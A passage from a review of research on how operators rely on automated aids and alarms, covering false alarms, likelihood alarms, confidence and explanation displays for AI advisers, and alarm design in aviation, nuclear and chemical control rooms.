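The chemical-plant experiments showed no obvious effect of false alarms on reliance. In the first experiment, every student whose green lights were right at least 86% of the time relied on them, even when nine in ten red lights were false. However, the groups with the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights, which could have hidden an effect. Reliance was very sensitive to misses once students could check. In the second experiment, students checked none of the green lights when 98% were correct, but about 40% of them when 93% were correct.

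Schuler pooled experiments in which people used an aid for one task while doing another. Compliance rose with the share of alerts that were true (a regression coefficient of 0.74), and reliance rose with the share of silences that were correct (0.89). Operators also checked more as either share fell. Checking appeared more sensitive to missed events (−0.90) than to false alarms (−0.52), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The analysis compared compliance only with the share of true alerts and reliance only with the share of correct silences, so it doesn't rule out that false alarms also reduce reliance.

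Overall, the experiments support a partial separation between compliance and reliance. Misses left compliance largely unchanged, while false alarms reduced reliance in some experiments but not others. The perceived danger of a miss may partly explain this, but the evidence comes mainly from one experiment with mixed results.

Comparing two alert thresholds is more practical for a designer. Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to keep a cursor on a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. Twelve pilots had an alert that produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and 12 others had one with a lower threshold that produced four false alarms for every miss.

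The pilots whose alert had the lower threshold were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a sensitivity score of 3.38 compared with 1.89. They also tracked the target more accurately, presumably because they spent less time checking the traffic display while the alert was silent. In some conditions they responded about a second later. Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain the improvement in detection, and they warn against applying the result to alerts that are false most of the time. About 70% of the alerts in their low-threshold version were true.

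### Tests of likelihood alarms

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms with six students, who did a joystick tracking task while monitoring numbers with the help of either a two-state or a four-state alert. According to Schuler, each student completed roughly 8,000 trials, and the four-state alert helped only when the tracking was difficult. Wickens and Colcombe add that it improved monitoring but had no effect on tracking. This makes sense if people have enough time to examine every alert when the tracking is easy.

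In *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, Clark and Bustamante (2008) had 40 students decide which engine alarms to investigate during a simulated flight. Students made more accurate decisions with likelihood alarms than with ordinary alarms, especially when the probability of a malfunction was 10% rather than 90%. This makes sense because sorting alerts by probability is more useful when most of them are false.

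Manzey and colleagues report that likelihood alarms significantly improved decisions when participants had no other source of information. If operators can check the raw data, the alert level adds no information beyond what a check would provide, but it can save them unnecessary checks. Wiczorek and Manzey compared likelihood alarms with binary ones in a 2014 experiment in which participants also had other tasks. Du and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that operators use an aid largely to divide their attention, so that the benefit appears in their other task.

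In both of their experiments, Wickens and Colcombe also compared the binary alert with a three-level version, but the extra level gave no general advantage. It made tracking slightly worse in the first experiment, and in the second it slowed responses when the alert was visual and the tracking was difficult.

Their counts of events suggest a reason. With the lower threshold, 72% of binary alerts were true, compared with 71% of top-level alerts and 50% of middle-level alerts in the graded version. Pilots therefore learned no more from a top-level alert than from a binary one, and a middle-level alert was too likely to be true for them to postpone it. In the invented example, by contrast, a red alert is seven times as likely to be true as an amber one. Extra levels can help only if the detector's readings separate probable events from improbable ones, which a designer can check in past records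 before adding the levels.

Fletcher and colleagues (2017) also found no improvement when participants searched simulated sonar returns for targets. Rings on the display showed how likely each return was to be a target. The rings influenced where participants looked and how readily they reported a target, but didn't make them better at distinguishing targets from noise.

### Which reliability figures to disclose

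A designer can also leave the alert unchanged and tell operators how reliable it has been. This information describes the aid's overall record, whereas a confidence score applies to a single case. Du and colleagues compared three ways of presenting this record. Their 60 participants steered a simulated swarm of drones while looking for people in the photographs it took.

A detector alerted participants to possible threats, but they had to leave the steering display to check the photographs. Each participant worked with a less reliable and a more reliable detector. One group learned how often each detector was right overall (74% and 90%). A second group learned each detector's predictive values, which are how often its alerts were true (54% and 78%) and how often there was no threat when it stayed silent (92% and 97%).

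The third group learned the alarm's hit rate (87% and 93%) and its correct-rejection rate (69% and 89%), which is the share of harmless cases in which it stays silent. Medical tests usually come with these two figures, called sensitivity and specificity. The experimenters made sure all participants could calculate the figures they received.

| Figures disclosed | Reliance, less reliable detector | Reliance, more reliable detector | Total score, less reliable detector | Total score, more reliable detector |
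|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall success rate | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

Reliance in the table is the share of silent trials in which participants neither checked the photographs nor reported a threat. Participants who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates checked more often than the others and scored lower overall because they steered worse. Knowing the rates did not significantly change compliance, detection accuracy or how much participants said they trusted the detector.

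A likely reason is that the correct-rejection rate measures how often the aid stays silent when there is no event, while participants needed to know how often silence was right. Those who heard "69%" may have thought that silence was right 69% of the time, when it was right 92% of the time. They would have needed the base rate to work out the second figure, and the experimenters didn't give it to them. The overall success rate also understated how trustworthy silence was, but participants who were given it scored about as well as those given the predictive values.

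Du and colleagues also treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance. By that standard, if silence is correct 92% of the time, an operator should check about eight silent cases in 100. But the operator doesn't know which eight contain a threat, so checking eight is probability matching again. If all silent cases look alike, the best policy is to check every one or none, depending on the consequences of a check and a miss. The scores don't depend on this argument and still support disclosing predictive values or overall success rather than hit and correct-rejection rates.

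The format of the figures also matters. In a 1998 study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 48 physicians worked out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. They were correct in 10% of cases when they received probabilities and in 46% when they received the same information as counts of patients. Telling an operator that "of 590 alerts, 95 were true" likewise gives a count and spares the operator the calculation. The counts have to come from the operator's own workplace, since a different base rate would change them.

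A stated reliability figure may also matter less as operators gain experience with the aid. Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave participants either correct or incorrect statements about an aid that was 75% reliable, then observed them over two or four days. The statements had no effect on compliance or reliance. In Schuler's own experiments, participants who were given reliability figures adapted to the aid only slightly faster than those who were not.

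## Showing the aid's confidence and reasons

An operator can't tell from an aid's overall record which of its recommendations to doubt. If the operator knows only that the aid is right 80% of the time, every recommendation looks equally trustworthy. If the operator would also be right less often without the aid and can't check its advice, the best policy is to follow all of it, including the 20% that is wrong.

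Many aids can also estimate how likely each recommendation is to be right, and a confidence display shows the operator that estimate. In an invented example of how much this could help, an aid makes 300 recommendations, and 240 (80%) are right. Its confidence is high in 200 cases, and 190 of those recommendations (95%) are right. Its confidence is low in the other 100, and only 50 are right. An operator working alone gets 70% of cases right, whether the aid's confidence is high or low.

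| Policy | Right in 200 high-confidence cases | Right in 100 low-confidence cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator decides every case alone | 140 | 70 | 210 (70%) |
| Operator follows all the advice | 190 | 50 | 240 (80%) |
| Operator follows high-confidence advice and decides the rest alone | 190 | 70 | 260 (87%) |

The operator gains 20 correct decisions even though neither the operator nor the aid gets better at the task. The most important assumption is that the operator is no worse on the low-confidence cases than on the others. In practice, a blurred scan or an unusual fault may be difficult for both the operator and the aid. An operator who is right in 80% of the high-confidence cases and 50% of the low-confidence ones also averages 70%, but would gain nothing from the display. If the operator got only 40 of the 100 low-confidence cases right, deciding those cases without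 the aid would reduce the total to 230, which is worse than following the aid in every case.

The example also assumes that the aid's confidence is accurate, that the operator never overrules high-confidence advice, and that seeing a low-confidence recommendation doesn't influence the operator's own judgement. Even then, the operator still accepts the ten wrong high-confidence recommendations.

### Two experiments on confidence displays

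Sarter had earlier compared status and command displays for icing. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display for the same problem. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other received continually updated information about its confidence.

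The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better.

A later experiment with students found no such benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Each mission gave these factors different weights, and conditions such as rain could change the figures. An aid recommended one vehicle, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The aid was right 75% of the time, and students learned after each mission whether it had been right.

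For 67 of the students, each recommendation came with the label "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They knew that the labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. The other 64 saw no label. All the students used the aid at two levels of transparency, meaning how much of its reasoning it displayed. At the low level, a table showed how much weight the aid gave each factor. At the high level, the table also marked which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, and graphs showed every adjustment the aid had made for the conditions.

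With high transparency, students accepted more of the right advice and rejected about as much of the wrong advice as before, so they were better at telling the two apart. They also made correct decisions faster and rated their workload lower. The confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

Students did pay attention to the labels. When the aid was labelled only "somewhat confident", they rejected more of its wrong recommendations but also more of its right ones. They took longer and found the work harder, without becoming measurably better at telling right advice from wrong. Each label appeared in half the missions, so the changes in the two halves roughly cancelled out.

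The results probably differ from those of the icing study largely because low confidence meant something different there. As Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the pilots' aid was right 89% of the time at high confidence and only 25% of the time at low confidence. Pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice. This meant they rejected some good advice, but the policy was sensible because most of that advice was wrong, especially if rejecting a diagnosis of wing ice meant treating the tailplane instead.

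The students would have been wrong to reject all low-confidence advice, because 60% of it was right. Unless their own judgement was right more often than that, they should have accepted each recommendation whatever its label. The label could then help only by prompting them to check more carefully, and they already had time to check every recommendation.

Pilots flying an approach have less time to spare than the students did. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may depend more on confidence information when they have other tasks, as participants did in experiments where likelihood alarms helped. The pilots could also correct a wrong response during the approach, whereas each student made a single choice. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

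How the aid expresses its confidence may matter less. In two studies by Bartlett and McCarley, participants judged whether orange or blue dots dominated an image. The aid gave its certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, but none of these formats improved how well people used its advice.

### Following more advice without judging it better

A display can improve operators' accuracy just by getting them to follow the aid's advice more often. If the aid is right more often than the operator, this helps on average, even though the operator is no better at noticing the aid's errors. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) therefore distinguish reliance from appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Seven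 reported that a change to the aid or its display improved it, five reported that the change did harm, and six reported no clear effect.

For a choice between two options, the effect of a new display on accuracy is

change in accuracy = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *w*,

where *p* is the share of advice that is right, *r* is the increase in how often people follow right advice, and *w* is the increase in how often they follow wrong advice. If *r* and *w* are equal, people have simply become more obedient. Accuracy still rises as long as the aid is right more than half the time.

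An experiment on used-car prices came close to this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. The aid was OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, and the experimenters chose the listings so that it was right on 75% of them.

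The model had assessed each price three times, using the photographs alone, the car's specifications alone, and both together. One group of 60 saw only the combined assessment. A second group also saw the two separate assessments, a third saw the combined assessment with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three assessments with an explanation for each.

| Display | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
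|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| All three verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

With the richest display, participants followed 9.6 percentage points more of the right advice than with the simplest, but also 8.4 points more of the wrong advice. The formula gives an improvement of 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points, which matches the table. If the aid had been right in only 40% of cases, the same changes in behaviour would have reduced accuracy by 1.2 points.

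Participants rejected 30.5% of the advice overall, and about two thirds of the rejected advice was correct. Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have given 75% accuracy. Accepting more advice improved accuracy in this experiment, but it would be a poor substitute for detecting the aid's errors if a mistake could be dangerous.

When shown the separate verdicts, people rejected wrong advice significantly less often (35.8% of the time, down from 41.9%), and the gain in overall accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations raised accuracy by about three points, a gain that passed the planned one-sided test. They didn't measurably reduce how often people rejected wrong advice, but Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

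When the separate verdicts agreed, people who saw the agreement followed 80.0% of the right advice, compared with 70.8% among those who didn't, but they rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5%. Seeing conflicting verdicts had almost no effect on behaviour, although the researchers had expected the display to help most in those cases, because a conflict might warn people to look again.

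Agreement didn't indicate accuracy in this experiment, because the aid was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. It was also weaker evidence than it looked, because both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake about a car twice. Participants weren't necessarily foolish to find agreement reassuring, since it often does indicate accuracy elsewhere and they received no feedback that could have taught them otherwise. The result shows how easily people can mistake repeated output from one source for independent confirmation.

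### When reasons expose errors

Reasons should be most useful when the operator can check them against the case. In the vehicle experiment, the student could do this by comparing the aid's graph with the map. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. A reason for calling a car overpriced is harder to check, because a buyer can confirm that a door has a scratch without knowing how much the scratch should lower the price.

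Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared different kinds of task. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then its explanation, and could change their answer after each. The explanation was either text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the system.

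Seeing the system's explanation made people more confident in their own answers but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the system's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed about the same when they saw the system's answer (3.66 before and 3.61 after, on a five-point scale), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

In the second experiment, 100 people each attempted ten puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People without AI help scored 24.6%, while the four groups with it scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each answer made no significant difference compared with the AI's answer alone. People who saw a written explanation corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, but with 20 people per group this difference could be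 due to chance.

The third experiment used written logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, answered ten questions each. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
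| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations led people to accept right answers and correct wrong ones more often. People with these explanations were also the only group to do better than the AI alone, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

The difference may arise because people can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but must first match a verbal account of a visual puzzle to the shapes. But the explanations for the logic questions may simply have been better, because ChatGPT-5 wrote them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, wrote those for the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and error correction, which suggests a misprint in one of them. The benefit is large, but the comparison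 needs to be repeated with the same model in both tasks.

People may not check an aid's reasons even when they can. In the vehicle experiment, the graphs made the aid's mistakes visible, but participants didn't reject wrong advice more often. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gegoff and colleagues in which transparency did lead participants to reject wrong advice more often, but only when they knew that the aid was less reliable. In a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

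### Leaving the doubtful cases to the operator

With a confidence display, the operator decides which advice to follow. The designer can instead build the division of work from the invented example into the system.

Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened in the puzzle experiment if the system had done this. Their rule automatically accepted the AI's most probable answer if it was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the answer given by a participant who had seen the probabilities. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than the participants did, but it would have accepted 95.0% of the AI's right answers, while the participants accepted 75.8%.

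The participants therefore had useful information that they didn't fully use. However, the researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it may do less well on new puzzles. The rule also prevents the operator from catching any error the AI makes with high confidence, which could be unacceptable in a cockpit or a hospital.

An aid can also abstain, giving no recommendation when its confidence is low, so that doubtful advice cannot influence the operator. This may be better than a warning label, since even a visibly wrong route influenced some of the helicopter pilots. In the invented example, the operator loses nothing when the aid abstains, because low-confidence advice is no better than a coin toss between two options. But if such advice were right 60% of the time and the operator alone only 55% of the time, abstention would make the result worse.

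The display should also show explicitly when the aid has no recommendation. Operators need to take more care in that case, but if the display shows nothing, they may assume that all is well, as they would with a silent alarm.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people respond to the advice they do receive when an AI adviser sometimes withholds it. They analysed the answers of 455 people who used an AI adviser to make eight financial decisions, such as how to invest or which credit card to choose. Participants chose an option, saw the advice and could then change their choice. One group saw the message "No advice available" instead of advice on two of the decisions, while the other group received advice every time.

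On the last two decisions, both groups received advice. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial expertise highest, those whose adviser had abstained earlier switched to its recommendation 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those whose adviser had not. Everyone else switched 68.1% of the time with abstention and 73.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in abstention's effect between the two kinds of participant was statistically significant.

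Wolczynski and colleagues explain this by the effort of reconciling advice with one's own opinion. People who think they know the subject have more to reconcile, so an occasional break from advice may leave them more willing to listen. The instructions for the abstaining adviser may also have contributed. Participants were told that it gave advice when its input would be beneficial, which could make its advice seem more valuable.

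The experiment didn't test whether abstention helps people detect errors, because the adviser abstained at random and all of its advice was sound. Each question had two equally good answers, and in the last two decisions, if someone had already chosen one of them, the adviser recommended the other. Some of the extra acceptance therefore came from people switching from one good answer to another. An exploratory analysis suggested that abstention also made the self-rated experts more accurate.

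### Why more information doesn't always help

Extra information can leave operators worse off because they need time to read it and can misjudge how much weight it deserves. In theory, an ideal decision-maker who could take it in without time or effort would not be worse off on average, because they could ignore whatever wasn't useful.

Showing more detail doesn't always slow decisions. Students in the vehicle experiment decided faster with the more detailed display and found the work easier, probably because the graphs showed results they would otherwise have had to calculate in their heads. But they had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision. Tatasciore and colleagues advise care with such displays when time is critical, as in ship navigation. With confidence labels, students spent longer on the low-confidence recommendations and reported more work, but didn't judge them any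 better.

A convincing reason can persuade an operator to accept a wrong recommendation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if it seems coherent to a reader, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and useful if it helps the reader do something, such as make a better decision. A language model can produce a plausible explanation that is neither faithful nor useful. An operator who judges the advice by how sensible the explanation sounds will then trust it for the wrong reason.

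Even a faithful explanation may distract from the case itself. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model worked were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors. They also cite a study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no useful content increased trust.

For their own display, Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement can't falsely reassure operators. Because participants ignored the conflicts they saw, the researchers also suggest explaining why the verdicts differ or adding the system's confidence. These changes would be worthwhile only if conflicts predict errors, which a designer would have to establish from the aid's past results.

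## Position, sound and number of simultaneous alerts

The physical form of a message affects whether an operator notices it, understands it and gives it the right weight, even if the wording stays the same. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than 100 alarms came on within the first few minutes. Two official investigations, described in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), found that operators struggled to pick out the alarms that needed action. They also found that some important alarms were outside the operators' direct view and sounded no different from minor ones. Operators couldn't silence the alarms without also stopping every light from flashing, because one button did both.

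### Where a message appears

Operators are more likely to see a message if it is close to where they are already looking, and its position can also make it seem more important. Berner, Maisiak and colleagues studied this in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision*, with 70 hospital residents who used a program that ranks possible diagnoses. They called a diagnosis prominent if it was among the first ten listed. Goddard's review noted that clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was prominent.

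If the correct diagnosis is fifteenth in a ranked list, 14 wrong ones are above it. Trusting the top of the list helps a doctor when the program ranks the diagnoses well and hurts when it doesn't, and the doctor can't tell from position alone whether the ranking is good. Cases that the program ranks badly may also be hard for doctors, so position may not explain all of the difference in how well doctors do when the correct diagnosis is ranked high or low.

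People also have habits about where to look for new information. Summers (1988), in *System Status Display Evaluation*, tested cockpit displays for NASA, including an alert list that put the newest message first within each urgency level. Most pilots read down the list and expected the newest message at the bottom. The designers had followed guidelines from an earlier standardisation study, and Summers recommended reviewing those guidelines.

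Pilots took about 25% longer to deal with a fault when the switches were on an overhead panel than when they were on the status screen or along its edge. Their times and workload ratings were the same with a touch screen as with ordinary keys beside the screen. Most pilots preferred the touch screen, although it sometimes made them switch on the wrong component or turn one on and off in rapid succession.

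### Pictures and text

The NASA experiment also compared pictures with text. Twelve pilots, who averaged 6,800 hours in commercial jets, flew approaches in a fixed simulator based on the DC-10. Each flew alone, as if the other pilot were incapacitated, and had to deal with three fuel or hydraulic faults during each nine-minute approach.

The pictorial display showed a diagram of pumps, valves and pipes, with colour indicating which parts had failed. The text display named the same components in a similar arrangement, with words such as "on" or "off" underneath. Pilots took 1.3 times as long to complete the repairs with the text display. Several said they had to read the words and then relate them to what they knew of the system, whereas the diagram made the system's condition obvious.

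Pilots didn't make significantly fewer errors with pictures. They rated their workload lower with pictures when the controls were on or beside the screen, but the format made no difference to their ratings when they had to use the overhead panel. All of them preferred pictures.

Summers also compared a paper checklist with instructions that appeared on the status screen and disappeared as the pilot carried them out. Pilots took twice as long with the paper checklist, and this time their errors also differed.

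| How the pilot handled the fault | Paper checklist | On-screen instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Completed it by the listed procedure | 38% | 66% |
| Completed it another way | 16% | 7% |
| Completed it after making errors | 30% | 22% |
| Got it wrong or didn't finish | 16% | 5% |

However, the experimenter noticed that pilots were following the on-screen instructions without diagnosing the fault. Clearing the instructions from the screen had become a game for them. Command displays carry the same risk. The experiment didn't include wrong instructions, so it couldn't measure how much harm this habit might do.

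Pictures may help less when the message is simple. In a 1989 experiment by Reising and Hartstock, 12 pilots flew simulated fighter missions with three kinds of warning. They did better with complete messages than with abbreviated ones, but adding a drawing that showed which switch to press gave no further advantage. A complete sentence can identify a switch, but the connections among the many parts of a hydraulic system are easier to see in a diagram.

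### Sight, sound and touch

A visual message can carry detail and stay available for as long as the operator needs it, but the operator has to look at it. A sound reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere, but other noise can mask it, and the operator cannot check it again once it stops. Vibration also reaches someone who is looking away, and it works in a noisy place, but it carries little detail and requires physical contact. Many airliners shake the control column to warn that the aircraft is close to a stall, a message that needs almost no detail. In an automated car, the choice of signal can also affect how quickly the driver takes back control.

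Designers often combine these channels so that one attracts attention and another explains the problem. The simulator in the NASA study used sound, a light in front of the pilot and a coloured message.

| Alert level | Sound | Light | Message colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Alternating high and low tone, every 3 seconds until the pilot cancels it | Warning light | Red |
| Caution | Steady tone, every 10 seconds until the pilot cancels it | Caution light | Amber |
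| Advisory | One chime | None | Cyan |

Pilots often missed the advisories or responded late. If a pilot was busy when the chime sounded, the only remaining cue was a line of text on a side screen. Part of the measured delay came from the scoring, because pilots acknowledged a warning or caution by pressing the light but had to open the right page on the status screen to acknowledge an advisory. Pilots responded sooner when they had on-screen instructions, and Summers suggests these gave them a second chance to notice an advisory.

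Flashing can interfere with the message it is meant to highlight. Operators from a Finnish nuclear plant where new alarm messages blinked said they sometimes missed one when they glanced at the list. They preferred a design in which only an asterisk beside the message blinked and the words stayed visible.

### Matching the signal to the urgency

Faster, higher-pitched and louder sounds generally seem more urgent. Urgency coding uses these differences, along with colour and position, so that operators can judge before reading the message how soon they need to act. It works only if the signals that seem most urgent are assigned to the most urgent events.

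If a signal is too mild, the operator may miss an event that needs attention, as the pilots did with the advisories. Missing a minor fault may be acceptable, but a minor fault can get worse. In the NASA simulator, low hydraulic fluid first produced an advisory. When it led to a loss of pressure, the pilot got a caution, which is a stronger signal.

If a signal is too strong, a minor event can pull the operator away from a more important task. Too many strong signals also make it harder to find the urgent ones. In a hypothetical case, 100 alarms come on together, five need immediate action, and the operator takes three seconds to read each one. If ten alarms have top priority, including those five, the operator can read all the top-priority alarms in 30 seconds. If 80 have top priority, reading them takes four minutes. There may have been a good reason for each of the 80, but together they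 make the top level nearly useless.

### How one fault sets off a flood

Suppose a cooling pump stops. This triggers one alarm for the pump and another for low flow in the pipe. The temperature then rises past two limits, triggering an alarm at each. A backup pump starts, and the system reports that too. The operator now has five messages about one fault. In a large plant, where each system depends on others, a single fault can produce hundreds.

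An alarm flood differs from false alarms because every message in it may be true. Raising each alarm's threshold wouldn't solve the problem, since the readings have left their normal range. The operator has to work out which event came first and whether any of the alarms come from a separate fault.

How many alarms an operator can handle depends on the task. Hand, in *The Keys to Operator Performance*, reports experiments in which university students responded to alarms that arrived at different rates. In ten-minute sessions, response times were about the same for one to ten alarms, but at 20 the alarms began to queue. In one-hour sessions, a marked queue formed only at 30 alarms per ten minutes. Dave Strobhar, an engineer who presented the results, concluded that the common target of ten alarms in ten minutes is very conservative. However, the students didn't have to run a plant, and alarms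 that require diagnosis take longer than those that need only a simple response.

### Grouping, hiding and ranking alarms

Designers can arrange alarms by plant system, so that a cluster of lights shows where the trouble is. Traditional control rooms do this with tiles, small labelled windows that each have a fixed place and light up when something goes wrong. Operators learn to recognise an alarm by its position without reading it. A scrolling message list gives more detail, including the order of events, but operators have to read it line by line. In a 1984 experiment by Kragt, 24 chemical-plant trainees did worse with a sequential list than with alarms shown side by side, and the gap grew when there were more alarms.

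Software can also reduce the number of alarms before they reach the operator. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes several ways of doing this.

| Rule | Alarm affected |
|---|---|
| Check the plant's operating mode | Low pressure during startup, when low pressure is normal |
| Wait before giving the alarm | A reading that crosses its limit for a moment |
| Keep only the highest limit | "High level" once "very high level" is on |
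| Keep only the cause | "Low flow" after "pump stopped" |

The designer then has to decide whether to filter, suppress or prioritise the alarms that the software picks out. Filtering removes them completely. Suppression takes them off the main display but lets the operator call them up. Prioritisation leaves them visible but marks them as less important. Filtering gives the cleanest display, but designers can't foresee every accident, and an alarm that is redundant in most accidents may be vital in another. With suppression, the operator has to do extra work to retrieve such an alarm, and with prioritisation, the operator has to look past the less important alarms to find the rest.

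Operators may also need alarms that seem redundant. After a reactor shuts down, they use many of the expected alarms to confirm that each step has happened. If the software removes these alarms, operators need another way to check.

Early tests of alarm reduction had mixed results. In 1985, Baker and colleagues tested seven two-person crews with a system that removed about half the alarms. Crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late, and removing alarms made little difference. Fujita later tested nine three-person crews with a system that ranked alarms by colour. The crews found the first fault no faster than with ordinary alarms, but they found a second fault faster in three of four scenarios.

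In a 1992 study, Fink and colleagues suppressed the alarms that usually follow a reactor and turbine shutdown. Operators missed half as many of the unusual alarms as they did with ordinary tiles. Like Fujita's result, this suggests that suppression mainly helps operators notice a problem that alarms from the first fault would otherwise hide. Baker's study did not show this benefit, although its late events could have revealed it.

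### The nuclear control-room experiment

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored an experiment (NUREG/CR-6691) because many earlier studies had changed several features of an alarm system at once. Six two-person crews of professional operators from the Loviisa plant in Finland used a full simulator at Halden in Norway. Each crew handled 16 scenarios, half simple and half complex, for a total of 96 trials.

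The researchers compared three displays. The first showed about 1,400 alarms as tiles on eight screens, and the second had tiles for a smaller set of important alarms, plus message lists. The third combined message lists with alarms drawn into the diagrams that operators used to run the plant. The researchers also compared unprocessed alarms with two levels of reduction. Removing nuisance alarms cut the number by about 50%, and also removing redundant alarms brought the total reduction to about 75%. The software either suppressed these alarms or moved them to separate low-priority screens.

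For each scenario, the researchers compared five plant readings with the values that ideal handling would have produced. They also scored the crew's actions against an expert's plan, asked for workload ratings, and stopped each scenario three times to test what the operators knew about the plant.

None of the alarm features had a significant effect on the plant readings. Every crew detected the faults and handled them effectively. The display and the amount of alarm reduction had modest effects on the other measures, but these mostly depended on how complex the scenario was. The researchers used a lenient test of significance and made many comparisons, so some of these effects could be due to chance.

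The operators' preferences were much clearer.

| Feature | Choice | Operators who ranked it first (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Important tiles plus message lists | 8 |
| | All alarms as tiles | 2 |
| | Alarms in plant diagrams plus message lists | 2 |
| Reduction | About 75% | 10 |
| | About 50% | 2 |
| | None | 0 |
| Less important alarms | Suppressed but available | 10 |
| | On separate low-priority screens | 2 |

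Operators said message lists helped them reconstruct the order of events, but when a list filled up, they stopped scrolling and turned to the tiles. When too many tiles were lit, they had trouble finding the new ones. They also feared that someone might read the low-priority screen by mistake. They noticed no important alarms among those the software had set aside, but some still worried that it might remove one. One operator wanted the maximum alarm reduction only if the logic was completely correct.

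The researchers think performance hardly changed because operators adapted. If one display became crowded, they used another, and they also had the simulator's plant diagrams and graphs. One operator said he stopped using the alarms once he knew what the fault was. Every version was also well designed, with colours to show priority even when the software removed no alarms. The researchers had left out a display with only message lists because it had proved unacceptable in earlier studies.

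Alarm design may still matter, because the study compared good designs in a control room with plenty of other information, and six crews are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the designs. A poor alarm system in an older control room could do much more harm. The researchers suggested repeating part of the experiment in a conventional control room and adding a condition without alarms to see how much operators depend on them.

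### Fewer alarms in an ethylene plant

A later test made a much larger cut. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a simulator study with 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. After a refrigeration compressor failed, the operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves and shutting off pumps while excess gas burned in a flare. During this work, the operator also had to find a valve that had stayed open although the display showed it as closed.

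Each operator went through four such scenarios. In two, the original alarm system produced about 250 alarms, and in the other two, a redesigned system that took account of the plant's condition produced about five. The researchers also varied whether software carried out most of the shutdown. When it did, the operator's control actions fell from about 120 to eight.

Operators reported a substantially lower workload with five alarms than with 250, and some called the change a "no brainer", but the plant flared about the same amount of gas. The automated shutdown reduced both workload and flaring. The article concludes that response time, workload and flaring fell by 35% to 70%, but this range combines the effects of the alarm reduction and the automation.

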